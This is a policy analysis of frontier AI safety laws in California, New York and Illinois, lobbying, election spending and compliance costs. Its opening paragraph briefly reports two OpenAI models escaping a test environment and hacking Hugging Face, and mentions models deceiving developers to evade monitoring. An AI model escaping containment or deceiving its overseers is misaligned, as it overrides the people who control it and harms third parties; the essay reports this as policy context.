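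The final law also defines an incident more narrowly. Under the June text, a model that did something no user had asked for could count if its behaviour showed an increased risk of critical harm. In the final version, as in California's law, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, though a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that this triggered no disclosure rule. New York's law was not yet in force, but the June definition would arguably have covered the incident, and the final one probably doesn't.

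OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill after Hochul aligned it with California's law, even as a super PAC was targeting Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly. Lehane still preferred a federal standard but told the *New York Times* that the two state laws together were "a big step in the right direction" (quoted in Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). This support is weak evidence that the companies were enthusiastic about regulation. A company that already has to comply with California's law loses little if New York copies it, and it avoids having to follow a different one.

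### Illinois and the auditors

SB 315 is harder to explain in that way, because it contains the audits that California and New York had dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how the audits will work. From 2028, a developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's requirements for its safety framework. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

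The rest of the law resembles New York's, with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it protects whistleblowers. The House passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

Anthropic had backed the earlier Illinois bill, SB 3261, and by late May OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 too. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audits as premature, because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. TechNet also opposed the audits. But auditors only have to check whether a company has done what its framework promised, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, and they have until 2028 to prepare. The objection would be serious if they had to decide whether a model was safe.

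OpenAI's endorsement is evidence against the simple form of the double-standard critique. SB 315 had a definite duty, a starting date and a penalty, and OpenAI could have stayed silent while the trade groups argued against it. The law also does not grant what Lehane had asked of California nine months earlier. Signing the European code does not count as compliance in Illinois. A developer can comply with a federal rule instead of the state's only if the federal rule is at least as strict and includes independent audits.

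OpenAI's support may still have been partly tactical. It had just been criticized for backing SB 3444, which included a shield against lawsuits, and its support probably wasn't needed for a bill that passed unanimously. The company also had a reason to want state laws to be similar. On the day the House passed SB 315, it released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet all three states' requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It described the three laws as the beginnings of "a de facto national framework".

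These motives explain Anthropic's position less well, because it had backed SB 3261 when that bill would also have made developers liable for some harms to children. SB 315 left that liability out and doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, so OpenAI accepted an auditor without any new exposure to lawsuits. A narrower double-standard critique, that companies resist liability and control over releases but will tolerate inspection, fits OpenAI's record reasonably well but not Anthropic's.

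### Did the laws ask for anything new?

Critics also attribute the companies' support to another cause: the laws mostly require what the companies were already doing. Supporters of the laws agree that the requirements largely match existing practice. Anthropic said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. In a letter included in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The extent of the match varies by duty.

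| Duty | What companies did before | What the laws added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta had published one | The developer must follow it, and must explain any important change within 30 days |
| Report on each new model | Most published "system cards" or "model cards" of varying quality | Required contents, published no later than the model's release; an adequate card is enough |
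| Report serious incidents | Companies decided what to disclose, and when | A duty to tell the state within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Report risks from internal use | No routine reports to a state | A confidential summary, usually every three months |
| Protect whistleblowers | Company policy and general employment law | Specific protection and an anonymous channel, in California and Illinois |
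| Admit an independent auditor | Outside experts tested some models before release | A yearly check on whether the company follows its framework, in Illinois |

The critics are mostly right about frameworks and model reports. A company that already publishes both will need lawyers to check them, but it won't have to change its business much. But voluntary practice had gaps. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and didn't publish a model card for about three weeks. SB 53 requires developers to publish the report by the time they release the model. New York's legislature also found that not all developers were providing "consistent and sufficient" information.

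Incident reporting was a bigger change, because companies had been free to keep incidents private. Whistleblower protection was also a bigger change, at least for OpenAI, which until 2024 had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. The audit requirement was new for most developers too. Anthropic was a partial exception because its safety policy had promised roughly yearly outside reviews since 2024, so the Illinois law probably burdened it less than its competitors.

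The most important change may be that a company can no longer quietly drop a promise. Anthropic gave this as a reason to support SB 53, arguing that without the law, competition would tempt developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A company that can't slow the race alone would have reason to want such a law even if it required nothing new when it passed. Gounardes made the same argument in May 2026 when he proposed adding outside checks to New York's law. In his memo, which appears on Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, he wrote that companies cut corners partly because they think their rivals are doing so.

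A developer can still lower its standards openly, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. The laws may even encourage companies to promise less, because they can now be fined for breaking their own frameworks but not for writing vague ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a published commitment that a developer "may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find it had broken. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. It may have done this only to keep the legal requirements clear, but a company could use the same arrangement to promise less in the document that a state can enforce.

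In 2022 OpenAI resisted turning its own safeguards into a legal minimum in Europe, but in 2026 it supported laws that made some of its practices compulsory. It already followed the practices in both cases, so existing practice can't fully explain its shift. Something else must have changed, whether its view of the risks, the politics or the terms on offer.

In August 2026 OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This would be a substantial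 new duty covering the kind of incident that SB 53 had missed at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already started paying for such safeguards after that incident, so a legal requirement would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that hadn't.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers by raising costs for smaller ones, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often couldn't absorb the costs of regulation. If the amendment applied only above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, most of the smaller developers Kimura was worried about would be exempt.

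## How do the companies exert influence, and what does the money support?

Lobbyists and election campaigns cost a company much more than endorsing a bill, which is almost free. Much of the lobbying and campaign money goes to Washington, where Congress could override the state laws that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed.

### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Both figures come from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

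POGO's total includes money from companies on opposite sides of the dispute over chip exports, so it doesn't show which side the money supported. Nvidia raised its yearly lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million while it was trying to end a ban on selling its best chips to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had publicly argued for strict controls on chip exports. President Trump relaxed the ban in July 2025 and lifted it that December.

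The older technology companies spend more than the AI start-ups. In the table, the first-quarter figures for 2026 come from a list published by the campaign group Tech Oversight. The second-quarter figures come from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
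|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $4.1 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, compared with the $4.4 million given here, so POGO seems to count some spending that these figures leave out. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company.

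American law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise, but not how much they spend on each subject or what they ask for. Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Axios adds that all the major developers were following the government's plans for AI safety standards. Both companies also had urgent business with the government that summer. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to its models going offline, and the government delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model.

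Anthropic's lobbying spending more than doubled in a year, but the company had so many other interests at stake that the increase is poor evidence that it was campaigning for or against safety laws. Meta's larger total is just as hard to interpret, because Meta also lobbies about social media.

Companies often share lobbyists. According to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, the six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about one for every 1.7 members of Congress. Thirty of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six. The same firm may therefore lobby a congressional office for companies that disagree in public.

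### Trade associations

A company can oppose a bill through a trade association instead of in its own name. Google and Meta, for example, could leave it to CCIA to oppose California's SB 53.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with experts from government, universities and advocacy groups. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees said trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of such models, and some thought large members had more control over an association's decisions than small ones. One expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it.

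But an association can oppose a bill that important AI companies support, as several did over the audits in Illinois's SB 315. An association has to take a position its members will tolerate, and members who would lose from a rule usually care more about it than those who could accept it. This probably makes associations more hostile to regulation than their average member.

Membership in a trade association is therefore weak evidence of what any one company wants. A better test is whether a company that backs a bill also tells legislators that its association doesn't speak for it. If it stays silent, it can take credit for supporting the bill while its membership fees help pay for the campaign against it.

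### The two election funds

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two rival networks of super PACs are fighting over AI.

The larger network, Leading the Future, wants rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its backers. In April 2026 the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

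That announcement may include money that doesn't appear in public filings. Citation Needed, a website that tracks the network, lists $80.8 million in contributions to its super PACs. The rest may be pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Adding up the affiliates' accounts can also count the same money twice. In the second quarter, for instance, Leading the Future gave $10 million each to two other super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, and had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

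Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, but the company has other links to the network. *The Influence Machine*, a Substack essay, quotes a report in Transformer that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, helped design it. OpenAI replied that Lehane was not involved in the fund's legal strategy, a denial that does not cover other parts of its design. He had earlier helped start a cryptocurrency industry fund that served as the model for this one.

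On the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to three super PACs, campaigns for AI safety rules. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up its network in response to Leading the Future. Anthropic gave it $20 million early in 2026 and reportedly another $20 million in late July (Earle, 2026, "Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress", *New York Post*).

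Public First Action has donors other than Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June. If Anthropic's second gift came on top of that, the company has supplied less than 40 per cent of the money. As a nonprofit, Public First Action doesn't have to name its other donors.

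| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Rapid development and lighter regulation | AI safety rules |
| Known backers | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and other investors and executives | Anthropic, reportedly with $40 million |
| Money it says it has raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Position on Alex Bores | Opposed | Supported |

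Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations by AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million before the midterm elections. The total covers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's sides, so it is a better measure of how much the industry cares about AI policy than of how much it opposes regulation. Given what Anthropic has spent, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

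Issue One reported that in 2025 Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" for two new super PACs of its own, one of them focused on California.

The two networks clashed most directly over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. Public First Action gave $3 million to a super PAC that supported him, part of what Earle describes as a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member.

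It is unclear how much the AI money affected the result. Both sides spent heavily, and voters in a Manhattan primary have many other reasons to prefer one candidate. Axios judged in July that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

Defeating Bores also couldn't undo the RAISE Act, which was already law. But it kept him out of Congress, and it may discourage other legislators from sponsoring AI bills, since they could fear the same attack without knowing exactly why he lost. There was also some backlash. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers attributed this to anger at the spending against candidates who favour regulation.

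The funds' other results look more impressive than they are. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, according to a news article reprinted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had won 10 of the 11 races it entered, all but Bores's. A fund can get such a record by backing people who were going to win anyway. It may still gain something, since a new member of Congress is likely to take its calls.

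Some of the spending is hard to trace. In May, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission hid what they were buying by paying through shell companies. The allegation comes from a group that wants tighter campaign finance laws, but if it is right, the public filings show only part of what the network does.

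### One national standard, or none

The most valuable concession AI companies could win in Washington is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. Later that year, an attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed.

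In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. It also asked officials to draft a federal law that would pre-empt the state laws. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 about seven months later.

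Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed regulation by the states, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, because a patchwork of laws would make compliance difficult. All three were among the ten technology companies that spent the most on lobbying. The Senate still rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, which suggests that lobbying money doesn't reliably get results, at least on a question that attracts this much attention.

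The patchwork argument has some merit, since conflicting definitions or reporting forms would waste employees' time without making anyone safer. But many differences between state laws are not conflicts. For example, a company that reports an incident in time for New York also meets California's longer deadline. The argument also gets weaker as states copy one another's laws, which New York largely did when it revised the RAISE Act.

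A company that wants only consistency across states should care that there is a single rule, but not much about how strict it is. A company that wants no rule can use the same words, so readers can tell the two requests apart by asking what would bind developers once the state laws were gone.

| Proposal | What would happen to state laws | What would bind developers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | States could not enforce most AI laws for ten years | Nothing new |
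| OpenAI's advice to the White House, March 2025 | Companies that worked with the federal government would get relief from them | Voluntary agreements |
| Dario Amodei's proposal, June 2025 | A federal standard could replace them once it existed | A duty to disclose safety policies and tests |
| Executive order, December 2025 | The Justice Department would challenge them in court | Nothing, unless Congress passed a law |
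| OpenAI's plan for states to converge, 2026 | They would stay in force and come to resemble one another | The state laws |

By this test, the moratorium was a way to have no rule. The proposal did not require Congress to write a federal law during the ten years, though its supporters could say that Congress would. Companies already free of state laws would have had little reason to press for a federal one.

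OpenAI's advice to the White House in March 2025 would have replaced binding state laws with voluntary cooperation. By 2026 it was asking states to pass laws similar to one another, which could serve as a national baseline until Congress acted. The later position is a much better fit for a company that wants coherent rules, because developers would have legal duties in the meantime.

The convergence plan could still hold regulation back if OpenAI treated the first state's law as the maximum and objected that stronger laws elsewhere would create a patchwork. So far OpenAI hasn't done this consistently. It accepted audits in Illinois that California and New York don't require, and then asked California for tougher rules.

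Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Amodei argued in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so quickly, and proposed a federal transparency standard that could then supersede state laws. Anthropic therefore accepts pre-emption in principle but wants the federal rule to exist first.

Even that order of events could block stronger state rules. If Congress had adopted a transparency standard in 2025 and barred states from going further, Illinois could not have required audits in 2026. Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may add to, but then companies would not get the uniform rules they ask for. The Illinois law partly addresses this problem, because a federal rule would replace its audit requirement only if that rule also required audits.

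### Public comments

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before making it final. They also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. Anyone can reply, but companies have the staff to send long technical submissions, and some scholars worry that these can overwhelm officials, a problem usually called information capture.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments after removing very short submissions, near-duplicates from mass campaigns, and other unsuitable files. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against documents they had labelled by hand.

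Businesses' comments contained less evidence than other people's, which counts against the idea that businesses were overwhelming regulators with it. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

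Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal argument to their associations. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but other organisations also cited their own. Across all comments, 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of self-citations.

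Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. This seems right, but counting citations can miss the advantage AI companies are most likely to have, which is knowing the results of tests on models that nobody else has seen. A developer can describe those results in a comment without citing anything. The study's business category also included many companies that don't develop frontier models.

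The study also does not measure whether the comments changed anything. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. They also point out that industry has large advantages elsewhere, including in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

They are harsher on companies that call for "evidence-based policymaking" but supply less evidence than their critics do, and suggest that the phrase may be a way to delay regulation. That is possible, but citing few references is not good evidence that a company intends to delay.

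### Safety research as an argument

AI companies know more about their models than governments do, and they pay for much of the research on how to make AI safe. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use this research to steer legislators away from binding rules. Yew and Judge base the argument on company statements, legal texts and earlier scholarship, and do not test whether such research has changed any legislator's mind.

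Their best example is evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Developers' voluntary safety policies depend on these tests. A company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and it describes the tests as rigorous enough to show when it has. But when legislators propose to regulate, companies describe the same science as too young. OpenAI called such tests "nascent" in 2023, and Anthropic used the same point in 2024 to argue against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" in California.

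Yew and Judge think the two claims reinforce each other. Calling the science rigorous makes voluntary policies look sufficient, and calling it young implies that the government's job is to fund more of it. The companies also help pay for that work. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to an AI Safety Fund that supports independent researchers, and Meta has given universities grants to develop new tests.

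The two claims are compatible, however. A test may reliably show that a model can help someone break into a computer system, while no test can yet show that a model is safe. A company could honestly rely on the first kind of test in its own policy and object to a law that required the second. By 2026 Amodei was also calling for mandatory tests by outside bodies, which counts against the idea that Anthropic was only trying to delay regulation. The argument that the science is too young is more suspicious when a company never says what evidence would be enough.

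Openness can serve a similar purpose. Google told the EU that open-source software was critical to innovation and should fall outside the AI Act, which eventually exempted some of it. Yew and Judge add that "open source" has no settled meaning for AI, so a company can call its model open, as Meta did, and claim lighter treatment without publishing everything the term used to imply. They argue that measures such as safety tests and open models can protect the public and also protect a company from regulation.

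Company money could affect research less directly. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, warn that technology companies pay academics and sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms. One of these conferences, FAccT, accepted their paper, so sponsorship evidently doesn't keep out strong criticism of the sponsors. It might still influence which questions researchers think to ask or are able to study, since the companies own most frontier models and the computers that run them.

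### How much of this is capture?

The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues most often mentioned companies' ability to decide which problems and solutions legislators discuss, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and selective sharing of information in nine. The interviewer had shown people a list of such methods, which may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

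The experts interviewed worried mostly about weak or absent rules. Only three discussed the use of regulation to hinder competitors, and two of them doubted that it applied to AI. One said that AI developers had yet to succeed commercially, so they had no market position to protect. That was reasonable in early 2024, but Campaign Legal Center now describes OpenAI and Anthropic as each worth close to $1 trillion. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter to rivals who spend a billion dollars on training a model, and this argument has held up better.

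Birhane and colleagues take a much broader view of capture. They list 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, hiring former officials, exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring existing laws. They searched for these in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

The 249 figure is a count of reports of conduct that could lead to capture, whether or not any policy changed as a result. Wei and colleagues would require an outcome that harmed the public. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 cases they did not agree on a single mechanism until they had discussed it.

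Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another because it dealt with the subject. The other 75 were a sample of Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. That gap probably reflects how the researchers found the articles more than how often companies lobby.

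## Do existing AI safety laws shut out smaller developers?

California, New York and Illinois wrote their AI safety laws to spare smaller developers. Each law puts its main duties only on companies that have both trained a very large model and earned very large revenue, so it can't directly shut out a start-up as the ladder critique predicts. Critics answer that the exemptions may not last, or may not help the companies that qualify.

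### Who has to comply

California (*California SB 53 September 2025*, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, 2025), New York (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and Illinois (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use the same two thresholds. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). It is a "large frontier developer" if its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue of any parent company or subsidiary counts, so a large company can't avoid the law by training its models in a small subsidiary.

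The final version of New York's law replaced an earlier test based on spending with the revenue threshold. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the earlier version also counted models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a frontier model. The final law dropped that provision. The revenue threshold helped well-funded newcomers most, because the earlier version would have imposed the full set of duties on a laboratory that had spent $200 million on training and sold nothing.

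The table shows what the laws require of a company that has passed 10²⁶ operations.

| Duty | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | All three states | All three states |
| Report critical safety incidents | All three states | All three states |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All three states | All three states |
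| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | All three states (Illinois from 2028) |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | All three states |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | All three states |
| Register and help pay for the regulator | No | New York and Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Fines for breaking these rules | None in California or New York | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York and Illinois |

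The last row is easy to miss. In California and New York a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million has to report a serious incident, but the clause on fines covers only large developers. (In California its employees could still sue if it punished them for reporting a danger.)

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are almost certainly above both thresholds by now. In mid-2025 *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide supporting the California bill, named only OpenAI and xAI as developers publicly known to have passed 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders usually have to estimate how much computing power a company used. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, reproduced by Public.Law (2026), requires New York's regulator to publish a list of the large developers that have registered, which will make it easier to tell who is covered from 2027.

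Whatever their revenue, Cohere and Mistral have no duties under these laws unless they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If one of them does, it will have only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. Newer American laboratories are the most likely to spend time above the first threshold but below the second. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars before it had a product, so it could afford a very large training run with almost no revenue.

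Chinese developers of open-weight models get no exemption for being foreign. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which probably includes offering it for download. But the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves out many of these models. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, released in December 2024, imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. Alibaba, whose revenue is far above $500 million, would take on every duty with its first model above the threshold. A state attorney general might struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American assets, so the laws could leave American incumbents slightly worse off against some foreign rivals.

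Most AI start-ups don't train large models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models. Cooley, another law firm, advises companies that retrain or substantially modify a frontier model to check whether they are covered, since computing used for later modifications counts toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the California and New York definitions seem to protect a start-up that makes modest changes to a downloaded model, because they depend on how much computing power the company itself has used.

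### What does compliance cost?

The most relevant estimate comes from a critic of New York's RAISE bill, in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how much work it would create for one frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. This version of the bill was tougher than the final law and included audits.

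The other published estimates concern different rules, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Who made the estimate | Rule | Cost for each company |
|---|---|---|
| Rinehart, using language models | An early version of New York's RAISE Act | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year |
| US Commerce Department | A proposed federal rule on reporting by AI developers every three months | About 333 hours a year, if it covered 15 companies |
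| Peko Wan, chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company | The same federal rule | $570,000–$815,500 a year |
| Germany's Federal Statistical Office | The EU AI Act's duties for a "high-risk" system | About $600,000 to start, then $100,000 a year |

The two estimates for the federal rule come from Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), and the German one comes from *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Three trade groups told the Commerce Department that its figure was much too low. They may be right, since government estimates of paperwork are often poor, but the estimates from language models are not obviously better. Rinehart, who calls all such compliance estimates "heroic", asked three models about the federal rule and got 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year's work.

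His highest figure for New York, 2,810 hours, is still useful because he opposes the bill and the figure is nonetheless small compared with what a frontier developer spends. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California government study he cites, those hours would cost about $283,000. A training run of 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $70 million in mid-2024, according to a paper by Heim and Koessler cited in *SB 53 FAQs*. Compliance would therefore add 0.4 per cent to the cost of the run and take less than 0.06 per cent of $500 million in revenue.

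Outside lawyers charge far more than an employee's wage. If every hour cost $1,000, the bill would be $2.8 million, or 4 per cent of the training run and just under 0.6 per cent of revenue. The hours probably don't include the auditor's fee. Suppose an Illinois audit cost another $5 million a year, which is an invented figure and probably high. The total would still be less than 2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that had to pay it.

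In the exclusion model described earlier, a rule keeps a rival out only if complying costs more than the rival expects to earn. A company that can raise $70 million for a single training run is unlikely to abandon it over compliance costs of this size, most of which begin only once the company has $500 million in revenue. The estimates leave out the safeguards that a developer promises in its own framework and must then carry out. These may cost much more than the paperwork, although the developer is largely free to promise cheaper ones.

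The fines are small too. In Illinois, a developer with revenue of $500 million could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2 per cent of its revenue, and up to $3 million for each later one, or 0.6 per cent. Ten violations could cost it up to $28 million, or 5.6 per cent. But because the maximums are fixed, they are a larger share of revenue for the smallest companies subject to them. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.002 per cent.

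### Could the burden spread?

Legislators can lower a threshold after a law has passed. California's legislators wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". New York's regulator can already add reporting requirements, but only legislators can change the revenue threshold, because it is in the statute.

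So far, California and New York have both loosened their thresholds, in each case before the law took effect. It would be reasonable to worry about tighter thresholds again if a serious accident involved a small developer's model, since legislators would be under pressure to cover companies of that size.

Even if the computing threshold stays the same, it will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell by 30 per cent a year, which is only an assumption, the run that cost $70 million in mid-2024 would cost about $12 million in mid-2029. Many start-ups could afford that. In these three states they would have to publish some basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but they would not need a framework or an auditor until their revenue passed $500 million.

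Europe gives small companies less protection than American law does. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU currently applies its safety and security duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Such a run would have cost about $7 million at mid-2024 prices, and the EU has no equivalent revenue test. Of the laws now in force, the AI Act therefore comes closest to what the critics describe, although a two-person start-up is unlikely to train a model that large.

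A growing company also takes on more duties when its revenue passes $500 million. If those duties cost $3 million a year and the company kept 20 cents of each additional dollar of sales, it would need another $15 million in sales to recover the cost. It might therefore delay a deal that would take its revenue from $499 million to $505 million, but it would still gain from growing to $600 million. California's law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to see whether companies are keeping their revenue just below the threshold.

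The laws give companies some time to adjust to this jump. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, and a company that qualifies in Illinois after the audits start gets 90 days before it must hire an auditor. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to prepare well before they reach the thresholds, so they will bear some of the cost early. The law firm also expects few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience. If the few qualified firms prefer their largest clients, a company that has just crossed the threshold could wait longer or pay more.

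New York also requires large developers to pay for its new AI office in "pro rata shares", but the provision doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, so the state's financial regulator will decide. The newest company on the list would pay as much as Google if the regulator divided the bill equally, but almost nothing if it divided the bill by revenue.

### Can an exempt company really ignore the laws?

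The critics' most plausible reply is that customers will ask exempt companies for the same documents. A hospital that receives a safety framework and an audit report from OpenAI may expect them from a start-up too, which could lose the sale if it has neither. Something similar seems to have happened after the GDPR, when websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones.

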